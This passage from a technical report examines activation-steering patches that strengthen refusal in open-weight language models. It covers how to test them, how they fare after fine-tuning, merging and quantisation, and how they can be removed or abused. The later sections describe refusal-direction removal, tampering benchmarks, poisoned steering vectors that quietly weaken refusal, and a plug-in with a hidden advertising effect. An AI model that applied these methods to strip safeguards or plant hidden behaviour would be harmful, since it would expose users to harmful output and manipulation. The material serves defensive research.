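| 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% |

With 1,000 prompts, a tester can tolerate five failures and still support the same claim as a perfect score on 300 prompts. The larger test also catches faulty recipients more reliably. A model that fails on 1% of requests has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 prompts, but only a 0.004% chance on 1,000. If a provider tests many derivatives with a small test, some bad ones will pass by luck.

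The prompts have to be independent for these figures to hold. If 1,000 prompts consist of 50 requests with 20 paraphrases each, a model that fails on one version will probably fail on others. When prompts come in groups of m with a correlation of r between their results, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 95 independent ones, so collecting more requests is better than collecting more paraphrases. Results on a fixed set of prompts also can't establish an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve by searching for prompts that work.

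For false refusals and domain skill, the tester should compare the two versions prompt by prompt. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless requests, the patch causes 30 new refusals and removes 5 old ones. The refusal rate rises by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The upper 95% limit is about 3.5 points, so the patch fails the 3-point test even though the measured rise is below 3. With 20 new refusals instead of 30, the upper limit would be 2.3 points, and the patch would pass.

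The whole test needs about 11,000 answers, including those for the five random vectors. At 300 tokens each and 2,000 tokens per second, a plausible speed for an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, generating them takes about 28 minutes. Testing all 1,966 direct fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B would take around 900 hours on one card, which a large provider could easily afford. Writing suitable questions for each model's field would be harder.

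### From chat to agents

A patch that passes in chat may need a different strength when the same model works as an agent, calling tools and reading their results over several turns. In an earlier study, Pinto had summarised this change with a single ratio for each model:

T = effect in the agent / effect in chat

A ratio above 1 was supposed to mean that a model amplifies steering when it works as an agent. Pinto has since tested six models at a wide range of strengths, using vectors that either induce refusal or bypass it, and found that the ratio depends on the steering strength. The table shows the strength needed for half of the full effect and how the ratio changes from low to high strengths. It omits two combinations that failed a check on whether the measurements were usable.

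| Model and edit | Half effect, chat | Half effect, agent | Change | Ratio, low → high strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% | 0.07 → 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% | 3.88 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% | 2.61 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% | 10.05 → 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% | 2.01 → 0.91 |
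| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% | – |

This is because the effect follows an S-shaped curve. If the curve starts to rise at a lower strength in the agent than in chat, then at some strengths the vector already works in the agent but does almost nothing in chat, and the ratio is huge. At high strengths both curves have levelled off, so the ratio is close to 1 however far apart they were at lower strengths. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at strength 9, although it needed about a fifth more strength in the agent than in chat. Qwen2.5-7B's ratio for inducing refusal was 1.04 at strength 53, although it needed over a third less. Someone who saw only these two ratios would wrongly conclude that neither patch needed adjusting.

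A refusal patch tuned in chat could therefore be too weak for a Llama agent but strong enough to cause false refusals in a Qwen agent. The evidence for an upward shift is weak because it comes only from Llama and is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for which strengths to include. The evidence for the downward shifts is stronger.

One of the excluded combinations shows why the tester must check coherence at every strength. When Pinto induced refusal in OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to nearly 100% at strength 30 and dropped to zero at 43, after its text had broken down. The agent's half-effect strength was 20 units above chat's according to the fitted curve, but 3.6 units below it when read directly from the data.

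Pinto also tried to predict the shift without running the agent, but predicted that Gemma-3-12B would need more strength when it needed less. Differences in the length of the activations didn't explain the results either. For now, the deployer has to measure the curve in the agent itself, and Pinto's rule is a reasonable minimum. It requires at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the half-effect point between them. The deployer should also keep its usual caching on during the test, because Pinto recomputed the whole transcript at every turn and many deployed agents don't.

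## What later fine-tuning does to a patch

An acceptance test shows only that a patch works on the version of the model tested. If the hospital fine-tunes its model again, the result may no longer hold, and the risk depends on how the hospital applied the patch. Further training can change an embedded edit's weights and the weights around them, while a runtime edit stays the same but the activations it acts on change.

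### Training over an embedded edit

Glass and colleagues ran the main test of embedded edits on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed refusal by taking all or part of the refusal direction out of the weights. The other shortened answers by amplifying a brevity direction. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the model generated its own answers, and training favoured those that a separate reward model scored highly.

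Neither kind of training was meant to undo the edits, but both pushed weakly against the refusal edit. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers (roughly 260) are refusals, and the reward model gives harmful answers low scores.

Glass and colleagues measured how much of an edit's effect survived with a ratio they call preservation:

preservation = (R_original − R_tuned) / (R_original − R_edited)

Here R is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 96%, the edited model 1%, and the edited model after supervised fine-tuning 51%. Preservation is 1 if the edit's whole effect survives fine-tuning and 0 if the model returns to its original behaviour. In this case it is (0.96 − 0.51)/(0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, so the edit lost about half of its effect.

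| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | Preservation, supervised | Preservation, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |
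| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.98 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF.

The edit still lowered SOLAR's refusal rate by 17 points after the supervised training, despite its negative preservation value. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited SOLAR the same training, its refusal rate rose from 60% to 79%, while the edited model ended at 62%. Preservation can understate what remains of an edit when the training itself changes the behaviour. In the other four models, the training moved the unedited refusal rate by at most 3 points.

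The brevity edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. RLHF left this effect intact in all five models. After supervised fine-tuning, an average of 73% of the effect remained. The three Llama models kept all of it or became even briefer, while Qwen3-14B kept 29% and SOLAR none. Qwen's answers were short to begin with, so its loss amounts to only about 10 tokens. Glass and colleagues don't report how long unedited models' answers were after supervised fine-tuning, so some of the Llama models' extra brevity may come from OpenOrca itself.

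Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades to the extent that the training data oppose it. OpenOrca contains some refusals but little that specifically rewards long answers. Their explanation fits the averages but not SOLAR's complete loss of brevity, and they didn't test it by varying the share of refusals in the data.

### How behaviour returns while the edit stays in place

The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that training put the refusal direction back into the weights. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly each edited matrix W writes along the direction d:

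recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A recovery of 1 would mean the matrix writes along d as strongly as it did before the edit. The average over all 20 runs was 0.004, and no run reached 0.02. Recovery was not reliably higher in runs where the behaviour came back than in the others.

Training changed what the matrices write along d about 2.9 times as much as what they write along a random direction. But the changes along d were nearly orthogonal to the pattern the edit had removed (average cosine 0.071).

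The behaviour must have come back by another route, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. In the original model, the middle layers recognise a harmful request and write a signal along d, and the later layers turn that signal into "I'm sorry". The edit blocks the signal, but the model can still recognise the request. One possibility is that fine-tuning on a few hundred refusals teaches the middle layers to write the signal along another direction and the later layers to read it there. The model would then refuse again even though the edited matrices still wrote almost nothing along d, and embedding the same edit a second time would not stop the refusals.

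A provider therefore needs a behavioural test to check that a patch still works in a derivative. Inspecting the weights can reveal that someone has removed the patch, but in these experiments the edit was more than 98% intact even in models where it had lost most of its effect.

The results also don't show that RLHF is gentler on patches than supervised fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the runs used different data and settings. The supervised runs had a learning rate ten times higher and more than twice as many training steps. Models trained on OpenOrca could also relearn refusal by imitating its written refusals, whereas in RLHF a model learns from its own answers, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals for the reward model to reward.

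These results may not carry over to safety patches, because this edit removed refusal and a safety patch strengthens it. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contain answers to harmful requests, so they may oppose a safety patch less directly than OpenOrca's refusals opposed this edit. But ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusal even without such examples. The brevity edit is a better guide to patches that amplify a signal, and its effect after fine-tuning ranged from fully preserved to absent. Most people who modify models use LoRA, which Glass and colleagues did not test.

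Research on editing facts supports this. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) describes editing a model's weights to add a false fact, such as "Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5", and then fine-tuning the model on data that never mention it. The model could still lose the fact, depending on the editing method and the new task. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that edits made with one popular method, AlphaEdit, fade more than those made with another, MEMIT. In one case, full fine-tuning slightly increased the share of MEMIT edits that succeeded.

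### Merging or compressing a patched model

No study found so far merges a model that contains an embedded activation edit, but the effect of plain averaging is easy to work out. Suppose a patch amplifies direction d with strength a, and someone averages the patched model with an unpatched copy:

½(W + a·d dᵀW) + ½W = W + (a/2)·d dᵀW

Averaging the weights of a patched model and an unpatched one equally leaves the patch at half strength. If one of four equally weighted models has the patch, a quarter of its strength remains. In a real merge the models' other weights differ too, but averaging dilutes the patch in the same way.

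Safety training seems to follow this pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions, and scores on a test of toxic output fell towards the pretrained level as the pretrained share grew. The merging method also made a difference in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026). Merges of 4-billion-parameter models that included a safety-trained one refused at most 25% of harmful requests with simple averaging, but up to 68.5% with TIES. TIES discards the smallest weight changes before combining the rest, so whether it would keep an embedded patch depends on how large the patch's changes are compared with those from fine-tuning.

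Merging can also preserve a model's refusals while losing its ability to judge how harmful a request is. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and the other to classify how harmful a request is. With all four merging methods, the merged model still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks but classified harm with at most 12.9% accuracy. The refusal training had made larger changes to the weights, so it dominated the merge. Testing such a model only on harmful requests would not reveal the problem.

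Quantising an embedded edit is also untested. Glass and colleagues consider it a possible threat because quantisation can restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget. Rough arithmetic suggests that a strong edit should survive. In a model as wide as Qwen3-8B, a typical entry of d is 1/64, so removing d changes a typical weight by only about 1/64 of its size. Most weights will round to the same 4-bit value with or without the edit. But the changes that do cross a rounding boundary add up because they all line up along d, while rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel. If rounding shifts each weight by about a tenth of its typical size, the compressed matrix will still write along d at about a tenth of its original strength, in a random pattern. That is tolerable for a full removal, but the rounding error would be larger than an edit that boosts a component by 5%.

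### When the model changes under a runtime edit

The most systematic evidence on fixed vectors comes from monitors, which read activations without changing them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to quantised and fine-tuned versions of the same models.

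This gave 2,520 cases but only 504 distinct combinations of model, topic, layer and update, because each combination had five probes trained on overlapping data. The table counts an AUC drop of at least 0.05 as large and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
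| Compressed weights (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the training, not from how the deployer serves the model. QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model, seems to do more damage than LoRA. But all the QLoRA cases used safety training data, while the LoRA results average over three datasets, so the two aren't directly comparable.

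The frequency of large drops varied even more by topic than by kind of fine-tuning. Over all updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe versus unsafe-sounding requests. The last figure is consistent with Tsatsos's finding that probes trained on the same prompts barely lost accuracy between a pretrained model and its successors. The rate for personal information may be high partly because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove it from text.

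#### Realigning the activations

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan recovered the lost performance without labels, using the same kind of map that translates probes between models. The map turns the new version's activations back into approximately the old ones, which the frozen probe can use. Of the 216 cases Duan tested, 111 needed repair, and the method fixed all of them. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Still, the probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repairs weren't accidental.

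#### From probes to steering

A steering vector might keep working after these probes fail, since a probe can learn any feature that separates the two classes, including small details that later layers ignore and fine-tuning easily disturbs. The vector might also fail while the probes still work, because steering depends on how the later layers respond. Duan's results apply most directly to patches with a switch, such as conditional activation steering, because the switch is a kind of probe.

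For an added vector, the map would have to run from the old activations to the new ones, as in Armstrong and colleagues' transfers between models. Nobody appears to have tried this to keep a patch working after fine-tuning.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, tested steering directly on quantised models. They computed vectors for positive sentiment and for longer reasoning on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 8-bit vectors were within about 9° of the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors within about 19°. Sentiment steering still worked at both lower precisions. It reduced accuracy on maths problems about as much at 8 bits as at 16, while the 4-bit comparison was inconclusive. Quantisation could reduce accuracy more than steering did. Without any steering, 4-bit Mistral solved 36.5% of the maths problems, down from 54.5%. Bhandari and Wade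 computed a separate vector for each precision, so they didn't test whether a deployer can keep using the 16-bit vector after quantising the model.

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested this with an edit against toxic text in two models of about 2 billion parameters. The edit shifts each token's activation according to which group of activations it lies closest to. On the 4-bit models, an edit fitted at full precision did not leave significantly more toxicity than one refitted after compression. The error margins rule out a difference larger than 14% of the toxicity that an ordinary steering vector leaves. The result is encouraging because this edit has more parts that could go wrong than a single vector, though the models were small.

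### How far the refusal direction drifts

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction in three chat models through ten passes of fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. The direction shifted most during the first pass, and it always moved a lot in the layers near the output. Anyone who fine-tunes a patched model therefore needs to test the patch again, even if the fine-tune was short.

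Derivatives often go through several rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B three rounds of LoRA training on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Llama's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5% after all three rounds, with final rates from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions first raised the rate only to 10.4%, but the Llama models trained on them last ended at 47.7% on average. Some rounds undid part of the damage, as when Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the final round of one sequence. The number of rounds since the last test is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

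How far the refusal direction has turned isn't a good guide either. In three of the six orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also mixed in 500 safety examples, about two thirds of them harmful requests. One method trained the model to imitate written answers to these examples, and another trained it to match the original model's token scores on them. The table shows the results after three rounds.

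| Training | Mistral: angle, attack success | Llama: angle, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0°, 52.1% | 0°, 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 43°, 69.6% | 27°, 38.3% |
| Tasks and written safe answers | 44°, 1.0% | 34°, 1.2% |
| Tasks and the original model's scores | 13°, 46.7% | 6°, 4.9% |

Mistral's direction turned by almost the same angle in the most dangerous version as in the safest. Staying close to the original direction mostly preserved the original behaviour, which for Mistral was already unsafe. The written answers raised Mistral's false refusals on harmless but alarming prompts from 13% to 66%.

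Training on written safe answers also changed how Llama refuses. Removing the original model's refusal direction eliminated 69% of its refusals. After the training, removing the direction recomputed from the new model eliminated only 6%. A patch that scales this direction might therefore do very little, even if the direction is correct. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always extracted the direction at the same layer, so a different layer might have given a stronger result.

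Changing the training method can reverse the edit a model needs. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on pairs of better and worse answers, it complied with only 3.4% of one set of jailbreaks but refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. A useful patch for that version steers away from refusal. The version trained on plain answers complied with 44.2% of the same jailbreaks, so it needs an edit toward refusal.

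### Fine-tuning that holds the direction in place

A modifier can also try to limit the drift during training. Du, Fan and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction r moves away from its starting value:

loss = task loss + α·Σ |r·h_now − r·h_start|

The sum runs over layers and over the tokens the model is learning to write. A strong penalty throughout training hurt task performance, so the preferred version applies the penalty only at the start, when the direction moves most. The next table gives the paper's results for Llama-2-7B, with attack success averaged over six tests.

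| Training | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| With 1,000 safety examples | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| With the early penalty | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| With both | 12.9% | 67.0% |

The penalty worked better than the safety examples and didn't reduce accuracy, though it requires a longer training run. Preserving more of the refusal geometry can reduce accuracy. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) penalises changes along several refusal directions at once. After training on just ten harmful examples, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 69–75% of the time with ordinary LoRA and at most 2% of the time with this method. But the model's accuracy on school maths problems was 67%, compared with 76% with LoRA.

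Neither team applied a patch afterwards. If a penalty keeps the direction where the provider found it, the provider's vector should still work, so modifiers who rely on such patches have a reason to try the penalty.

### When to retest, refit or withdraw a patch

The patch record should include digests of both the source model and the derivative on which the patch last passed testing, so that a deployer who finds a mismatch knows to retest. How much testing is needed depends on what changed.

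| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| 8-bit compression | Confirm that the edit runs, then repeat a sample of the test |
| 4-bit or stronger compression | Repeat the full test; reset the threshold of any switch |
| Any fine-tuning, including a LoRA adapter | Repeat the full test; reset the threshold of any switch |
| Merging | Repeat the full test; expect an embedded patch to be weaker |
| A new training method | Repeat the full test and compute a new direction for comparison |

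If there are too many derivatives to test at once, Duan's results suggest starting with the fine-tuned ones, and with patches for narrow topics such as personal information.

The full test should cover the model with the patch on and off. Suppose the hospital's patch originally cut attack success from 40% to 9%, and after another round of fine-tuning the patched model is at 21%. If the unpatched model is now at 55%, the patch still removes 34 points, slightly more than before. The underlying model has become less safe, and increasing the patch's strength may be enough to compensate. If the unpatched model is at 23%, the patch has almost stopped working, and the hospital should refit it by recomputing the direction on the new model and then choosing the layer and strength again. For an embedded patch, this comparison needs an unpatched copy given the same training, like the unedited models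 that Glass and colleagues used.

The hospital should withdraw the patch if the fine-tuned model now meets the limit on attack success without it, since the patch would then mainly add false refusals. It should also withdraw the patch if no strength meets the limits on both attack success and false refusals, or if random vectors work just as well. Any fault that remains needs another kind of fix, such as retraining.

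Switching off a runtime patch is simple, but withdrawing an embedded one after further training is not. If E is the change that the patch made to the weights and U is the change from later fine-tuning, subtracting E gives

W_tuned − E = W_original + U

The model learned U while the patch was in place, so U may include changes that work around the patch. In the models that Glass and colleagues trained, restoring the deleted refusal direction would give the model both its original refusal mechanism and the new one, and it might refuse too much. A modifier who plans more rounds of training could avoid this by keeping an unpatched copy, fine-tuning that copy each time, and fitting and embedding a new patch at the end.

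## Deliberate removal and malicious patches

Some people would rather have the unpatched model, and others might use a patch file to introduce a fault deliberately. Whether the first group can remove a patch depends mostly on what they can access.

### Who can get round a patch

| Person | Runtime patch | Embedded patch |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted service | Can't switch it off, but can search for prompts that still work | The same |
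| Customer who fine-tunes through a provider | Can't switch it off, but training can weaken its effect | Training can weaken its effect |
| Deployer who runs the weights | Can leave it out | Can use the original weights or retrain the model |
| Person who republishes the weights | Can leave it out of the copy | Can publish an unpatched or altered copy |

The user of a hosted service is in the weakest position to change the patch, provided the server rejects requests that try to do so. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who can only send text to a model can't use attacks on its internal activations.

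A customer who fine-tunes through a provider can do more damage, but the provider still runs the resulting model. It can test the model after every training job, refit the patch or refuse to serve the model. Checking only the training data is less reliable because customers can disguise harmful data to get it past a filter. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that defences which act during or after fine-tuning all need this kind of central control.

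Once a model's weights are public, nobody can stop a deployer from removing a runtime patch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that safeguards outside the model are "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". A runtime patch is one such safeguard. Encrypting the file or making the server check for it wouldn't help, because the deployer can edit the software that does the checking.

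A deployer who dislikes an embedded patch may not need to remove it, since the unpatched original is usually still available. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, but as Casper and colleagues point out, it couldn't have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. Someone who republishes weights without the patch can also affect many others, who may not know it is missing. Thousands of open text models are fine-tunes made specifically to disable safeguards.

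An optional patch can still do a lot of good. The hospital gains nothing when its model answers harmful requests, so it has good reason to leave a working patch on. Computer owners can also decline ordinary security updates, but those updates still protect the people who install them.

### What embedding adds

A deployer keeps an embedded patch without doing anything, and has to retrain or replace the model to remove it. Tests of models built to resist tampering can indicate how much effort that takes.

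Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). To exclude attacks that wreck the model, they counted only settings that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most a tenth.

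The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR, the best of the five defences, rehearses attacks during training. It lowered the worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% without the defence. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

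Defences did better against a mild attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the attack's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. The full-strength attack scored at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences compared.

None of these models had an embedded activation edit. But such an edit changes the weights along a single direction, and nothing in its construction makes it hard to undo, so it would be surprising if it outlasted defences trained to resist removal. Embedding the edit is therefore worth doing to prevent people from leaving it out by accident, but a provider shouldn't rely on it to stop anyone determined to remove it.

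### Making refusal depend less on one direction

Removing refusal is easy partly because so much of it runs along one direction. Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse even when that direction is missing. During training, it changes the activation h to

h′ = h − Q·M·r(r·h)

where r is the refusal direction. Q is 1 or 0 for a whole layer, M is 1 or 0 for each token in it, and each is 1 with probability p. At the preferred setting of p = 0.5, the refusal component disappears at about a quarter of all positions. The model still has to produce a refusal, so it learns to do so by other routes. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which the model must learn to break off. Training takes about 45 minutes on one graphics card.

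Before this training, removing the refusal direction made Llama-3-8B comply with 92.5% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with 0.2%, or 3.3% in another of the paper's comparisons. The compliance rate fell from 78.9% to zero for Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% for Llama-2-7B. The trained Llama-3-8B also refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 20% after the same training without the removal step. At p = 1, it refused nearly half of them.

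Xie and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks, but Hossain and colleagues tested them on ReFAT, an earlier defence that also simulates the loss of the refusal direction. Its worst-case score was above 0.74, as were all the others. So a model that has learned to refuse without its main refusal direction can still stop refusing after retraining.

A patch along the old refusal direction may do little for a model trained with DeepRefusal, as with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's safety-trained Llama. A provider could use DeepRefusal on its next release and keep the vector for derivatives of the current one, but the old vector would need testing on each of the new model's derivatives to see whether it still has any effect.

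### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

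The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

Filtering failed when the prompt itself contained the information. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The tests used multiple-choice questions and similar measures of knowledge, so they don't directly measure how much help a model could give in practice.

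Filtering gives much stronger protection than any patch, but a provider has to do it before training, so it can't fix a released model. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering gives durable results for whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering therefore isn't a substitute for a patch when the fault is in refusal.

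### Revealing the flaw

Publishing a fix reveals that copies without it can be exploited. In ordinary software, attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target machines that haven't been updated. This used to be slow. Anthropic, an AI company, notes that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after the fix in 2017, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, its model Mythos used patches to write code that reached 18 flaws, the first in 31 minutes and all within six hours.

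A general refusal vector gives away much less than a software patch. It reveals that the model sometimes fails to refuse, which anyone can discover by asking, and people with the weights can already compute a refusal direction. A patch for a narrow fault, such as a hidden trigger, is riskier because the direction may hint at what sets the fault off. Narrow fine-tuning poses a similar risk because it leaves readable traces in activations (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). The test set may well be the most revealing part of the package if it includes prompts that still work on unpatched models. A provider can publish the scores and the harmless prompts, and share the harmful ones only with people who need them for testing.

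Software security also has a model for timing the announcement. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, gives vendors 90 days to fix one. If the fix is ready by then, users get another 30 days to install it. Under a trial that Willis (2025) describes, the team also gives early notice of the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. The aim is to shorten what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap", which The Record explains as the time when a fix exists but the products that depend on it haven't adopted it.

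With model derivatives, this gap could last indefinitely, because many of their makers have moved on and will never apply the patch. Waiting for every derivative to be patched would therefore make no sense. A provider could instead announce the affected model family and a release date, give the patch privately to the largest deployers, and then publish it.

### Patches that carry a harmful edit

A file that can strengthen refusal can also weaken it. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) made vectors from example texts for harmless purposes, such as answering in Spanish or in lower case. They swapped a small share of the words in those texts so that the vectors also weakened refusal. Across eight combinations of model and purpose, 20–55% of harmful requests succeeded with the altered vectors. With unaltered vectors, the rate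 was below 11% in seven of the eight. On harmless prompts, the altered vectors mostly served their stated purpose as well as the originals.

A language model auditing the example texts flagged only 17 of the 960 altered ones. Subtracting the vector's component along the refusal direction worked much better, removing 82% of the added attack success on average. The same subtraction had achieved far less in Li and colleagues' tests of well-meant vectors. The difference is probably because the altered vectors did most of their damage through that one component. But subtraction can't clean a refusal patch, since it would delete the fix.

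A refusal patch could work as promised but also have a hidden effect. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a test plug-in that adds one vector to harmful requests and another to shopping questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusal of harmful requests from 84% to 98%, the same rate as a benign version. It also raised the share of neutral consumer questions answered with a mention of Coca-Cola from 27% to 98%, which a recipient who tested only refusals would have missed. Yan and colleagues report that their runtime defence reduced the manipulation by 80%.

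The plug-in needs code to choose between its two vectors. When Yan and colleagues instead added a brand vector and a refusal vector together on a smaller Llama model, the refusal rate fell to 56–68%, from 74% for the unpatched model, so a refusal test would have exposed the problem. Recipients can therefore reduce the risk by accepting only a list of numbers and applying it with their own software. This also protects them from files that run hidden code when opened, a risk Yan and colleagues found in four of the eight steering libraries they audited.

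Shared LoRA adapters pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public sites host hundreds of thousands of them and that users often deploy them after only a quick check. One detector that scans adapter weights caught none of the backdoored adapters made with a later method, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Monitoring the adapter as it runs looks more promising, and *LoRAScan* (2026) reports rejecting 98.49% of malicious inputs this way.

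An embedded activation edit is easier to inspect than an adapter if the recipient has the source model. The recipient can subtract the original weights from the patched ones, and the difference should match the change predicted from the direction and strength, apart from rounding. Any other change needs an explanation. Downloading the direction and embedding it oneself is even simpler.

### What a signature proves

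None of the eight libraries that Yan and colleagues audited checks signatures or checksums, but a tool for signing models is available. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that signs model files of any format and size, so it should also work for patches. The recipient uses the program to check the files against the signature and the claimed signer's identity. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the program, says that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard.

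| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches a known code | Who made the file, if the code came from the same place |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest or competent |
| Provenance record | What the maker declares about the model, data and method | Whether the declaration is true |
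| Recomputing the vector | The vector comes from the supplied texts | Whether someone has tampered with the texts |
| Acceptance test | How the patched model behaves on the test prompts | How it behaves on other prompts |

A provider that unknowingly derives a vector from altered texts can still give it a valid signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it describes signing as confirmation that a model is exactly what its creators intended. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out that recomputation has the same limitation, and they recommend testing shared vectors on harmful prompts even when their stated purpose is unrelated to safety. Yan and colleagues' plug-in is a reason to test ordinary requests too, including ones where somebody could profit from a biased answer.

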